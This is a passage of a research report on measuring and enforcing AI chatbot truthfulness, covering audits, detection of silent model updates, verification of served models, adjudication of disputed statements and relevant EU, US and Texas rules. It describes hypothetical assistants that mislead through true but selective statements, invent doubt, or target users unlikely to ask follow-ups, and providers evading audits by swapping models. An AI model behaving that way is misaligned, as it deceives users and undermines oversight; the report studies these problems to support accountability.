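The chatbots debunked more false claims but also repeated more of them. NewsGuard (2025) also calculates a "fail rate" that counts non-responses as failures, and this fell from 49% to 35%. Under a truthfulness standard that permits abstention, the same year would count as a decline because the chatbots repeated more false claims. If their accuracy stayed the same on the prompts they already answered, they were wrong on about 55% of the ones they newly answered (17 of the 31 percentage points), compared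 with 26% of those they answered before. This would suggest that they used to decline many of the prompts they were likely to get wrong.

The trend is less certain than the headline suggests because NewsGuard tests different claims each time. With only ten claims, one or two convincing ones can shift the average a lot. NewsGuard's *December 2024 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reported a false-answer rate of 40%, the *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reported 20%, and the *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported just over 28% for January 2026. Someone who compared December 2024 with August 2025 would conclude that chatbots had improved.

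### Why audits disagree

The choice of topics affects all of these results. Excluding sourcing problems, the broadcasters' journalists found significant issues in 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" but in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. All of NewsGuard's test claims are false, so a chatbot that denied every claim would get a perfect score.

Scoring open-ended answers also requires human judgement. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test with NewsGuard in which Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The caveat that Meta AI had found no official confirmation appeared only in the sixth paragraph. NPR did not count such answers as successful debunks. Another judge might give more credit for the caveat, especially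 under a standard that allows systems to express doubtful views with suitable warnings.

Multiple-choice questions remove most of this judgement and allow a much larger test. In Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, researchers gave six chatbots 150 new questions a day, based on that day's BBC reporting, for two weeks in February 2026. The top systems got about 95% right. This is consistent with the broadcasters' 45%, because choosing the right detail from a list is easier than writing a complete, well-sourced answer. The chatbots did much worse when a question contained a slightly false premise.

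Companies can correct the particular answers that an auditor reports. NPR tested six chatbots on 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods, and the chatbots debunked about three-quarters. The AI summaries in search engines did worse. Microsoft's search engine stopped generating summaries for the failed queries after NPR shared them with the company. Google called the queries rare and said it had already updated some responses. An auditor therefore needs to withhold some questions to find out whether a company has fixed the general problem.

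### Detecting a change

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see but is not publicly disclosed. A company might retrain the model, edit the system prompt or send some questions to a different model. In 2025, for example, the version of Grok on X ran with an altered system prompt on three occasions. Its developer blamed rogue employees for two of the changes and a bad update for the third.

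Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that offer models through APIs. All nine used dated or numbered versions, but only five documented a version name that customers could keep using, and only two published a central list of which version each general name currently referred to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" while replacing the model behind it several times. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering them was the one in the published safety evaluations. Six had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or competitive use in ways that could discourage independent tests.

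Outsiders can detect some changes anyway. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, together with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, so the method needs several samples from each of two periods:

1. Average each token's log probability in each period.
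2. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average these differences.
3. Shuffle the samples from both periods many times, and count how often a random split gives a difference at least as large.

If random splits of the responses rarely differ as much as the earlier and later responses do, the system has probably changed. In tests on altered versions of five small models, the method detected changes as slight as a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two rival methods. Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 services hourly for more than four months. They found nine likely changes at one company, Fireworks, in a total of 4.1 years of tracking across its services.

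Log-probability tracking does not require trust in the company's version names, and its cost depends little on the size of the model. But only 23% of the services that researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a way for users without special access to detect changes. Neither method shows whether the answers have become less truthful, and a harmless change of hardware or software can trigger an alarm in log-probability tracking.

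### Checking which model is answering

A customer may also want to know whether the service ever matched the certified model. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares answers from a trusted copy of the model with the live service's answers to the same prompts, and tests whether the two sets differ more than chance would explain. A certifier could save the trusted copy's answers during certification, so the test works even if the company keeps the model secret.

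A test that finds no difference is weak evidence that the models are the same. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) shows that a company can evade detection by using a cheaper model for only some answers. The same model can also give different results on different software, which could lead a tester to accuse an honest company.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test designed to be hard to evade because its prompts look like ordinary traffic. The tester checks where each of the service's answers ranks among many answers from a trusted copy of the model. If the models match, every rank should be about equally common. The tester needs that copy and the hardware to run it, so testing a leading closed model would require the developer's cooperation.

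*DiFR* (2025) points out that both tests compare overall patterns of answers. A tester with a trusted copy of the model can check an individual answer if the company also shares the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. The tester regenerates the answer and sees whether it matches, allowing for small numerical differences.

### Attestation from secure hardware

Attestation can let outsiders check whether a live service is running certified software without giving anyone a copy of the model. Some processors can run a program in a protected part of memory designed to stop the server's owner from reading or altering it. The chip calculates a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes, and signs it with a secret key. Trust in that key depends on the chip's manufacturer. An auditor, or the patient's app, checks the signature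 and compares the hash with the one on the certificate.

The fingerprint shows what software the chip loaded. It must also cover the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the system prompt, or the company could change them unnoticed. It can't cover web pages that the assistant will find later.

Users have to trust the chip's manufacturer and trust that the chip is physically secure. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers extracted secret keys from supposedly secure hardware using cheap equipment. A dishonest operator could use such keys to forge an attestation.

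The slowdown is typically only a few per cent on Nvidia chips with this feature. Large models run on many chips, so the attestation has to cover all of them and the connections between them. Apple has used a similar system for some of its AI features since 2024. The user's device sends data only to servers running publicly logged software. Attestation therefore looks feasible for leading models, but Abraham and Bucknall found no company in their sample that let outsiders check its API this way.

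### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof would remove the need to trust the chip. The developer publishes a commitment, which fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each answer, the developer supplies a proof that those weights produced it from the user's input. Users would have to trust only the cryptography, the software that checks the proof, and the certifier's word that it tested the model with those weights.

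Such proofs are still slow to generate. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an existing system, zkLLM, on Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. Generating one proof took 388 seconds, and checking it took 2.4 seconds. At that rate, generating 3,000 proofs one after another would take almost two weeks.

The paper's own method is much faster. The developer commits to all the intermediate values in a calculation, which took 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals only those on a path selected for checking. The proof is larger, about 3.4 MB instead of 183 kB, and the guarantee is weaker because most of the calculation goes unchecked.

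*NanoZK* (2026) makes a separate proof for each layer of the model, which lets many machines work on the proofs at once. A chain of hashes connects the layers, and the checker compares the commitment with the announced model. The proofs take about 6.9 kB per layer for models up to 768 units wide, the width of the smallest GPT-2 (2019).

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates how long it would take to prove how a developer trained a model, for sizes up to 13 billion parameters, by timing individual operations and adding up the times. Leading models are almost certainly much larger, though companies rarely publish their sizes. Full proofs for every answer from such a model are not yet practical, but spot checks may become practical sooner. Even a perfect proof would show only that the certified model wrote an answer, so it would not reveal that "grapefruit juice is fine" is false.

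### Proving what an assistant said

If a patient complains about the grapefruit advice, the company might deny that its assistant gave it. A screenshot is weak evidence because anyone can edit one. Signed outputs solve this problem. The company's server uses a secret key to compute a digital signature from the question, answer, time and model version. Anyone can check the signature with the company's public key, and the check fails if even one word has changed.

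A signature takes almost no computation and works with a model of any size. It proves that someone with the company's key signed the answer, so the company has to keep the key safe. The company could still attach the wrong version name. To prevent that, the key could exist only inside attested hardware running the certified software.

Patients may not save their answers, so a company could also keep a tamper-evident log. The company would hash each conversation, then hash the results together in pairs until one hash remains, and publish that hash. If it later altered or deleted a conversation, the log would no longer match the published hash. Proving that one conversation is in a log of a billion takes about 30 hashes, or roughly 1 kB. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this kind to help expose wrongly issued website certificates.

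A company could leave conversations out of its log, but if patients receive a signed receipt for each conversation, they can prove that an entry is missing. Outsiders also need to compare the published hashes, because a company could show different logs to different people. With these protections, an adjudicator could start from a record that neither side can change without being detected.

Content credentials are signed records of where a file came from. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) and can show who issued an image, video or document and which tools edited it. If the fake Ryanair picture had carried intact credentials from an AI image generator, a chatbot could have used them to identify the picture as AI-generated. But a screenshot usually removes the credentials, so their absence proves little. Valid credentials also don't prove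 that the contents are true, since a juice company could sign a leaflet that wrongly says grapefruit juice is safe with imatinib.

### One unannounced update

Suppose a certifier tests and approves a medicines assistant in March. In June, without telling anyone, the company adds an instruction to keep answers short and reassuring. The model's weights stay the same, but the assistant now tells patients that grapefruit juice is fine instead of warning them about it.

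| Check | Would it notice? |
|---|---|
| The same questions every day | Only if they include grapefruit or another subject that the update affected |
| An annual audit | Perhaps, but months later |
| Log-probability tracking | Probably within a day or so, if the patients' version returns log probabilities |
| Comparison with answers saved in March | Possibly, if the tester uses the same app as patients |
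| Attestation | Yes, if the certified fingerprint includes the system prompt |
| Cryptographic proof | Only if the proof also covers the system prompt, because the weights have not changed |
| Signed outputs and logs | No, but they would show what the assistant said and when |
| Content credentials | No |

If the company had replaced the model's weights instead, attestation and a cryptographic proof would both reveal it. A change in the search engine's results would be harder to catch, because the assistant's own software would be unchanged and the letter "x" would probably not trigger a search. Only questions that made the assistant search for information about medicines would likely expose the problem.

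After any alarm, the certifier still has to test the assistant's answers. Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring a company to disclose a change or have the system evaluated again when the system's capabilities change, its behaviour drifts measurably, or a component such as the system prompt changes. Repeating a test of 3,000 answers after every edit to a prompt would be expensive. The certifier could instead start with a smaller set of hidden questions about dangerous drug interactions, and repeat the full test if any answer is worse than before.

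## How could a disputed statement be judged?

Signed outputs can prove what an assistant told a patient, but not whether the answer broke a standard. Suppose the company behind the medicines assistant admits that the assistant said "Grapefruit juice is fine", but argues that "fine" meant an occasional glass. Someone then has to decide what the sentence meant, how far it was from the truth and whether an AI system should have avoided saying it.

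### From a sentence to a verdict

Evans and colleagues proposed a procedure for this in 2021. Evaluators first list the plausible readings of the sentence and weight each one by how likely a listener was to understand it that way. They then give each reading an accuracy score from 0 to 1 and add up the weighted scores. With invented figures, the grapefruit case might look like this:

| Reading of "Grapefruit juice is fine" | Weight | Accuracy | Weight × accuracy |
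|---|---|---|---|
| Patients can drink it freely | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| An occasional glass is safe | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.12 |

If the pass mark is 0.5, the sentence fails. It would fail even if every listener had understood it as the company says, because that reading scores only 0.4. When an answer makes several claims, evaluators extract the claims and score each one separately.

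The evaluators must also decide whether the falsehood was negligent. They can consider only information that the assistant could easily have found at the time or that its developer or owner should have given it.

Evans and colleagues illustrate this with an AI sales assistant that says its hats block almost all ultraviolet (UV) light, when they block only UVB. Since UVB is about 5% of the UV light that reaches the ground, the claim is badly wrong. The evaluators ask other AI sales assistants about the hats in the same situation. If almost all of them give a much more truthful answer, or say they don't know, the original claim was negligent.

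If the product page says "blocks UVB" and 19 of 20 other assistants repeat that or abstain, the assistant's claim was negligent. If the page says "full UV protection" and 16 of the 20 repeat that, the claim was false but probably not negligent. However, if the hat company had a laboratory report with the correct figures and never gave it to the assistant, Evans and colleagues would plausibly hold the company responsible, as if the assistant had the figures.

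This comparison works badly where few similar systems exist, or where the same incentive could make them all misleading. Twenty sales assistants might all exaggerate because exaggeration increases sales. The evaluators could build their own assistant for comparison, but doing so in every domain would be expensive.

Another option is to train a varied group of AI systems, as a benchmark, to predict the accuracy scores that careful evaluators would give. A statement is a negligent falsehood if the evaluators and the benchmark systems both score it below the pass mark. If the evaluators give the hat claim 0.1 and the benchmark systems give it 0.3, the claim is negligent. If the benchmark systems give it 0.7 instead, it is not negligent, because AI systems of the time could not reasonably have spotted the error.

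The benchmark systems don't have to do the assistant's job, such as selling hats, so one group can serve many domains. However, evaluators may find it harder to score single statements consistently than to say which of two is more truthful. Probability estimates also need an exception. If the evaluators put the chance of rain at 20%, the benchmark systems at 80% and the assistant at 60%, the assistant should not be penalised, because it came closer to the evaluators' estimate than the benchmark systems did.

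### Cheap checks and rare inquiries

Doing all this for every statement would be too expensive. Evans and colleagues suggest several tiers of inquiry, starting with cheap public software that anyone can run on a mildly suspicious statement. Each tier is meant to predict what the most thorough inquiry would decide, and a case moves up when the prediction is uncertain or when somebody, such as the company, is willing to pay. Few cases reach the top tier, so inquiries there can involve a panel of specialists or a jury with time to study the subject, and end in a published report.

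Suppose an assistant gives a million answers a month. Software checks them all at one cent each and passes 10,000 to a stronger system, which researches them at $1 each. A panel then hears the 50 hardest cases at $1,000 each. The total is $70,000, whereas having a panel judge every answer would cost $1 billion.

When a cheap check gives a wrong verdict with high confidence, the mistake never reaches the panel, so the panel would also need to examine a random sample of passed answers. If it found no errors in 300 of them, the rule of three would put the share of passed answers that are false below about 1%. That audit would cost $300,000, over four times as much as the month's other checks, so a regulator might repeat it only when the software changed.

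### Expert panels and prediction markets

An expert panel can hear both sides, explain its decision and reconsider it on appeal, but it is slow. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) cites a finding that, during the 2022 US midterm elections, the median professional fact-check appeared four days after the false story. That is too late to stop a rumour, but it would be quick for a complaint about an assistant. The shortage of experts is a bigger problem. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* points out that this shortage pushes fact-checkers towards overtly false claims and away from more nuanced ones, where an adjudicator would most want help.

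A prediction market lets people bet on the verdict. If a contract pays $1 when a panel finds the grapefruit advice negligent, and people are buying it for 90 cents, they think the chance of that verdict is about 90%. Evans and colleagues sketch a system in a footnote where AI systems and evaluators would both treat a central, subsidised market as a trusted source, and a change in its prices could prompt the evaluators to reopen an old verdict.

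Such a market rewards people for being right, whatever their credentials, but somebody still has to decide who won, so it suits a middle tier better than the top one. After the betting closed, a panel could choose one in 50 disputed statements at random, rule on those, and cancel the bets on the rest. A company might still be able to move the price by betting on its own assistant, especially on an obscure drug interaction that few other people bet on.

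### How Community Notes works

X, the social network formerly called Twitter, already runs a very large system for judging disputed statements. In Community Notes, volunteers write notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The software fits this formula to millions of ratings:

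- Predicted rating = *μ* + *i_u* + *i_n* + *f_u* × *f_n*

Here *μ* is a general average and *i_u* is how generous the rater usually is. The software works out each rater's viewpoint, *f_u*, from past ratings, and each note's viewpoint, *f_n*, from who likes it. In practice, the viewpoint scale runs roughly from the political left to the right. The note's helpfulness score, *i_n*, is the support that viewpoint can't explain. Laprevotte reports that a note must have a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, and pass some further checks.

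Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of 1, 20 have a viewpoint of −1, and all of them would give a typical note 0.2. All of the 80 and none of the 20 like Note A, while 70% of each group like Note B. Note A would win a simple vote by 80 to 70, but the formula gives it a viewpoint of 0.5 and a helpfulness score of only 0.3, so it stays hidden. Note B gets a viewpoint of 0 and a helpfulness score of 0.5.

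The software also lowers the score of a note with few ratings. Laprevotte's formula multiplies the score by *k*/(*k* + 8.97), where *k* is the number of ratings. Note B would score 0.46 with 100 ratings but only 0.35 with 20, and it would need 36 to appear. This protects against small groups of friends who rate each other's notes, but it also hides many good notes. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that had passed every other main check and found that a third had good enough ratings but too few of them.

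### How well Community Notes works

The notes that X displays seem to be accurate, at least on well-documented subjects. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate. Miller and colleagues work on Community Notes, but outside researchers did the study.

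Coverage is much worse. Only about 9% of notes ever appear, and the figure for Meta's similar system was 6% of more than 15,000 notes in September 2025, according to Engadget's *Meta asks the Oversight Board to weigh in (a little)*. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports that accurate notes are less likely to appear on more polarising subjects. It puts the average delay at 15 hours, by which time a post has typically reached 80% of its audience. Laprevotte gives an average of 26 hours from the time of the post.

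The absence of a note is therefore weak evidence that a post is true. *Fact-check?* (2026) looked at about 19,000 posts that users had asked X's chatbot, Grok, to check. Based on its figures, X displayed a critical note on about 7% of the posts Grok judged false and 1.6% of those it judged true. Grok makes mistakes too, and 37% of the notes displayed on posts it judged true disputed something other than the central claim, such as the framing. Unlike a system of critical notes, an adjudicator has to be able to find a statement true as well as false.

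Since September 2025, AI systems have also written notes, though people's ratings still determine which ones appear. In June 2026, X's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes that appeared, and it proposed the first note on 60% of the posts where someone else also wrote one. Miller and colleagues report that AI writers helped raise the daily number of displayed notes by 86% in a year.

It is less clear whether AI writes better notes. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes between September 2025 and March 2026. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer and found that X displayed 13% of its notes and 18% of human notes on the same posts. But the AI notes had usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on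 a post, AI notes had a slightly higher average helpfulness score (0.21 against 0.18). AI notes also got higher ratings than human notes from raters on the left, in the centre and on the right.

X trains its AI writer to produce notes that people will find helpful, but a note can seem helpful without being true. The AI writer also gives one company a lot of influence over which notes volunteers can choose from. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, warned in 2026 that power over the notes was passing to a tiny group of people who run bots.

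The greatest obstacle for complaints about AI assistants is that most conversations are private, so no crowd sees the answer. Even if the patient published the answer, volunteers from the left and right could share a misconception about grapefruit. Published complaints and notes might help an adjudicator find suspicious statements, but a panel that includes a pharmacologist would have to decide the hard cases.

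### Forethought's designs

In December 2025, Forethought proposed several tools that could give adjudicators better evidence. One of them, provenance tracing, would let anyone open a claim and follow its citations back to the original data, with a reliability score for each link. If the medicines company said its assistant had relied on a reputable website, the tool might show that the website cited a blog, which in turn cited the website. Forethought saw no obvious technical obstacle but did not report a working version of the whole system. Errors would also build up along a chain. If software traces each link correctly 95% of the time, it gets a whole five-link chain right only 77% of the time.

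Reliability tracking scores a person's or organisation's past statements by checking a sample of their claims, predictions and promises against primary sources and later events. There have been early prototypes. For vague claims, Forethought suggests averaging over the plausible readings, much as Evans and colleagues do. A good record could help an adjudicator decide which complaints to examine first, but it shouldn't decide a case, because a reliable assistant can still be wrong in that instance.

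In "pedantic mode", an AI system would avoid statements that are even ambiguously false or misleading. Forethought suggested a benchmark for this as a project that somebody could start. The benchmark would penalise a sentence that a fifth of careful readers could reasonably take to mean something false, whereas the 2021 weighting procedure might still pass it. Such precision would suit a drug leaflet better than a casual conversation about films.

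Forethought also wanted to extend community notes to the whole internet. AI would write the notes and predict which ones readers would find helpful, and those predictions would be checked against readers' actual reactions. AI note-writing had already been shown to work on X, and Forethought estimated its cost at 1 to 10 cents per tweet-length post.

### Questions that experts dispute

Better evidence will not settle every argument. Economists have studied minimum wages for years and still disagree about their effect on employment. Evans and colleagues would let an assistant take either side but penalise it for overconfidence. They would count "Having a high minimum wage does not reduce employment" as negligent, but would accept a version that said minimum wages "do not seem to" reduce employment much in most places and that many people read the evidence differently.

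A statement that includes a probability is not necessarily cautious. An assistant that claims to have weighed all the evidence and found God "exactly 72% likely to exist" is expressing great confidence in its estimate. Evaluators can also check some parts of a disputed question, such as what surveys of economists have found, and misreporting a survey is an error even if the wider question is disputed.

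Caveats can mislead people too. If an assistant that plainly knows pharmacology says it has no firm view on grapefruit but most doctors advise against it, a patient may conclude that the danger is doubtful. Evaluators should therefore penalise invented doubt about settled facts. The 2021 proposal does not do this, and says in a footnote that expressing less confidence always makes a statement less likely to count as negligent.

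Experts can rate answers on political subjects, but their ratings depend on what they look for. *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues, 2026) tested eight chatbots on 30 subjects in 15 countries, such as caste in India and secularism in France. One group of experts wrote or verified a short reference text on each subject. A different group scored the chatbots' answers from 1 to 5 for neutrality, factuality, balance and tone.

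Average factuality scores ranged from 3.75 to 4.38 by country, and balance scores were often lower. The typical fault was omission. In answers about Romania's hospitals, the chatbots described staff shortages and low spending but largely left out the fires and infection scandals behind much of the public's distrust. A standard that covers only false statements would not penalise such omissions.

Grok had the highest overall average in Dragomir and colleagues' study, but the highest rate of factual errors among the four chatbots in Forum AI's news test. The tests used different questions and probably different versions of Grok, and neutrality and tone made up half of the study's overall score. Dragomir and colleagues acknowledge that another panel might have scored the answers differently. A regulator could use such ratings to find subjects on which a chatbot is weak, but a difference of a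 few tenths of a point is poor grounds for a penalty.

### True statements that mislead

A critic of the 2021 proposal argues that a truthfulness standard could make manipulation worse. A company that profits from misleading people would switch to methods the standard allows, and people would trust its assistant more because it was certified. The critic compares the company to a chess program that is barred from giving checkmate with its queen but would still beat nearly everyone in other ways.

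The juice company's assistant might say, "Grapefruit juice is rich in vitamin C, and many people enjoy it with breakfast." Both claims are true, but a patient on imatinib could easily take them as reassurance that the juice is safe for them. Several assistants could also each supply one harmless-looking piece of a false conclusion without any single statement breaking the rule.

Evans and colleagues propose truthfulness amplification, in which the patient asks the assistant whether it has left out anything important. The critic doubts that most people would ask, and adds that an assistant that knew its users well could choose to mislead only those who wouldn't ask. Certifiers could ask such questions during testing, which doesn't rely on patients to ask, but they can't predict every omission that would matter to a particular patient.

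The argument is strongest if misleading truths deceive people as effectively as lies and the certificate greatly increases trust. Nobody has shown either for AI assistants. A regulator could investigate this by giving people true but misleading answers, with and without a certificate, and measuring what they then believe. Meanwhile, a certificate worded "rarely states clear falsehoods about medicines" would lead to less misplaced trust than one worded "truthful".

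Basing penalties on how false a statement is, rather than on the harm it does, could also mean the same fine for a trivial slip and a lie that earns millions. A fine large enough to deter the lie might drive honest developers out of business, while dishonest ones would treat a smaller fine as a business cost. A regulator could reduce this problem by adding the company's gain from the statement to the fine, but the investigation would take longer.

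### Who controls the arbiter

Anyone who can decide which AI statements count as false has a powerful means of censorship. Governments already take an interest in the truthfulness of AI, and the US government asks for "truth-seeking" models in its procurement rules. Evans and colleagues worry that politicians could appoint sympathetic judges, whose early verdicts would persist as precedents or through AI systems trained on them. The critic of their proposal expects the powerful to gain control by default. Even if nobody tried to take control, an evaluator might avoid contradicting a falsehood that 95% of the public wanted to believe.

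Having several evaluators, and separating certification from adjudication, would prevent any single body from deciding what is true. However, having more bodies also creates more chances for someone to capture one of them, and developers could choose the most lenient. Evans and colleagues therefore also suggest decentralised bodies modelled on Wikipedia or prediction markets.

Groups of raters can still control the outcome in a decentralised system. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated 5% to 20% of raters could suppress a helpful note. The Oversight Board, Meta's independent review body, warned in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026) that in countries whose divisions do not fit on a single scale, a misleading note could appear because the majority groups agreed on it, at a minority's expense. The board advised Meta to keep the system out of countries with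 a history of large disinformation networks until it had shown that its safeguards worked. In June 2026, Meta's *Community Notes PAO* said the company would consider the board's criteria but did not commit to any.

Abuse is easier to spot when the reasoning behind a judgment is public. Outsiders discovered the delays and hidden notes on X because it publishes its notes, ratings and scoring code. Meta gave its board only general figures, in confidence, so the board could not assess how well the system worked. An adjudicator could publish the readings of the statement it considered, the weight it gave each one, the accuracy scores and the evidence, and let the developer reply in public.

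Verdicts should also be provisional. Evans and colleagues want evaluators to keep re-examining them as evidence changes and, where feasible, to reverse the penalty if a penalized statement turns out to be true. An assistant could even say that the adjudicator would probably judge a claim false, then make the claim anyway so that people could reassess it. X, by contrast, locks a note's status two weeks after someone writes it.

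The strongest protection is probably to enforce the standard only against severe falsehoods, which any well-informed person would recognise as far from the truth. This would cover the grapefruit advice but not a cautious statement about minimum wages. A captured evaluator could still call dissent a severe falsehood, but outsiders could test for this by submitting unpopular opinions with full caveats. If the evaluator penalised these opinions, even people who disagreed about them could agree that it had broken its own rules.

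## What accuracy measurements do existing laws and standards require?

A panel that ruled on the grapefruit advice would need a law or a contract to make its ruling enforceable. The nearest existing rules are an accuracy duty in the EU's AI Act, a US purchasing rule that requires "truth-seeking" models, consumer law on advertising, and German law on damaging falsehoods. None sets a maximum share of statements that may be false.

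### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act's accuracy requirement covers only high-risk systems. These are either systems used for purposes the Act lists, such as sorting job applications, or systems built into regulated products. A general-purpose chatbot that a patient asks about imatinib may fall outside both groups.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle (European Commission, *Article 15*). The instructions for use must declare the system's level of accuracy and the relevant metrics, but the article sets no minimum figure. The Act's preamble ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art" (European Commission, *Recital 74*).

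Like the negligence test, this requirement becomes stricter as AI improves. But Article 15 applies to a system's overall performance, not single statements, so an assistant with high average accuracy could meet it and still tell a patient that grapefruit juice is fine. The consistency requirement might help more. If an unannounced update made the assistant much less accurate than its instructions declared, the provider would struggle to argue that it had performed consistently.

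Article 15 specifies no metric, so a provider has considerable choice in which figure to declare. For Claude Fable 5.2 on AA-Omniscience, it could declare a 12% share of wrong answers or a 57% hallucination rate, and both would be correct. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from the German research institute, includes a yes-or-no item on whether the accuracy, error rates and limits have been documented. A provider with a very high error rate could truthfully answer yes. A regulator would then have to argue that the rate was not "appropriate", with no numerical threshold to cite.

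The details of how to measure accuracy are supposed to come later. Article 15 requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, working with bodies such as metrology authorities. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that technical standards are meant to turn the legal requirements into concrete procedures. Such a standard could specify how a provider should measure and report accuracy without setting a minimum acceptable result.

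The EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, partly so that standards would be ready first. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page, the accuracy requirement now starts on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

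The compliance website myctrl.tools' *Art. 15 Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* puts the penalty at €15 million or 3% of global turnover, though it still shows the old starting date of August 2026. A fine of that size could deter a large company. But until metrics are agreed, it will be easier to punish a provider for failing to declare its system's accuracy than for selling a system that is wrong too often.

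### "Truth-seeking" models for the US government

The US purchasing rule is worded much more like a truthfulness standard. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. That December, the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agency spending, issued a memorandum on how to apply them, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025).

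The first principle, truth-seeking, requires models to "be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". Models must also prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second principle, ideological neutrality, forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

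Every agency that buys a language model must request four things from the vendor:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a model, system or data card, which is a document that describes how the developer built and tested the product
- tutorials or guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

Only the card is likely to contain any measurement. Vought notes that cards often include benchmark scores but does not require any particular benchmark or score.

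An agency can ask for more if it thinks the planned use calls for it. It can request information on what the developer did in training to affect factual accuracy, and the system prompts that specify how the model should respond when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. It can also request the methods and results of bias tests, and benchmark scores for bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy on ambiguous and straightforward questions. Because an agency may decide that it doesn't need the bias results, the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* overstated the rule when it reported that vendors would have to measure and disclose political bias.

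Another optional item is any change a vendor made to comply with the rules of a government other than the US federal government. A company that adjusted its model to satisfy Article 15 might therefore have to declare the change when selling to a US agency. The memorandum does not treat such changes as violations, but a vendor might worry about how an agency would view them.

Suppose a federal hospital buys the medicines assistant, and a nurse reports that it called grapefruit juice safe with imatinib. The untruthful answer appears to violate the first principle. The contract should let the agency terminate for default if the vendor refuses to correct the problem. PRIA, a service that tracks federal rules, adds that the order lets contracts charge vendors for decommissioning. But a vendor that corrected the answer could keep the contract, and the memorandum doesn't limit how many such answers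 the assistant may give before somebody reports them.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. In May the Department of Energy (2026) said agencies "must enforce" the principles when they buy language models. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the Office of Management and Budget extends it. It does not cover national security systems, although it encourages agencies to apply the principles to them. Models under a free open-source licence are also exempt, but agencies should still check them.

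Vought defends the rule as a way to get reliable answers without "harmful ideological biases or social agendas". A buyer can reasonably ask for accurate products, and a purchasing rule still lets a company sell a different model to other customers. The memorandum also advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive material, such as model weights, where possible.

The broad duty to be truthful comes with no test of whether a model meets it, and the memorandum leaves the development of general testing standards outside its scope. Each agency judges for itself, largely from documents that the developer wrote. An agency could therefore reject a model as untruthful because it gave a politically unwelcome answer. A published set of questions and a pass mark would make this kind of political capture easier to detect.

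### Texas and the one-in-100,000 claim

Consumer law can apply to claims about an AI system's accuracy even without a law specific to AI. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending it patient data in real time. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000.

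The state investigated under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act, an ordinary law against misleading consumers, and announced a settlement in September 2024. The Texas Attorney General (2024) described the company's metrics as "likely inaccurate" and said they might have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. The press release did not include a corrected rate.

Pieces denied any wrongdoing. It told the HIPAA Journal, a health privacy publication, that it believed it had stated its hallucination rate accurately, and that the press release misrepresented the agreement. The two sides settled, so no court ruled on the dispute.

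The figure would have been very hard to prove. By the rule of three, a certifier would need about 300,000 independent summaries without a severe error to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100,000. At five minutes each, checking them against patients' records would take a clinician 25,000 hours. A model could do the first reading, but if it missed half of the severe errors, the certifier would need 600,000 summaries. The company could instead count the errors that hospital staff reported, but that would miss any error nobody noticed.

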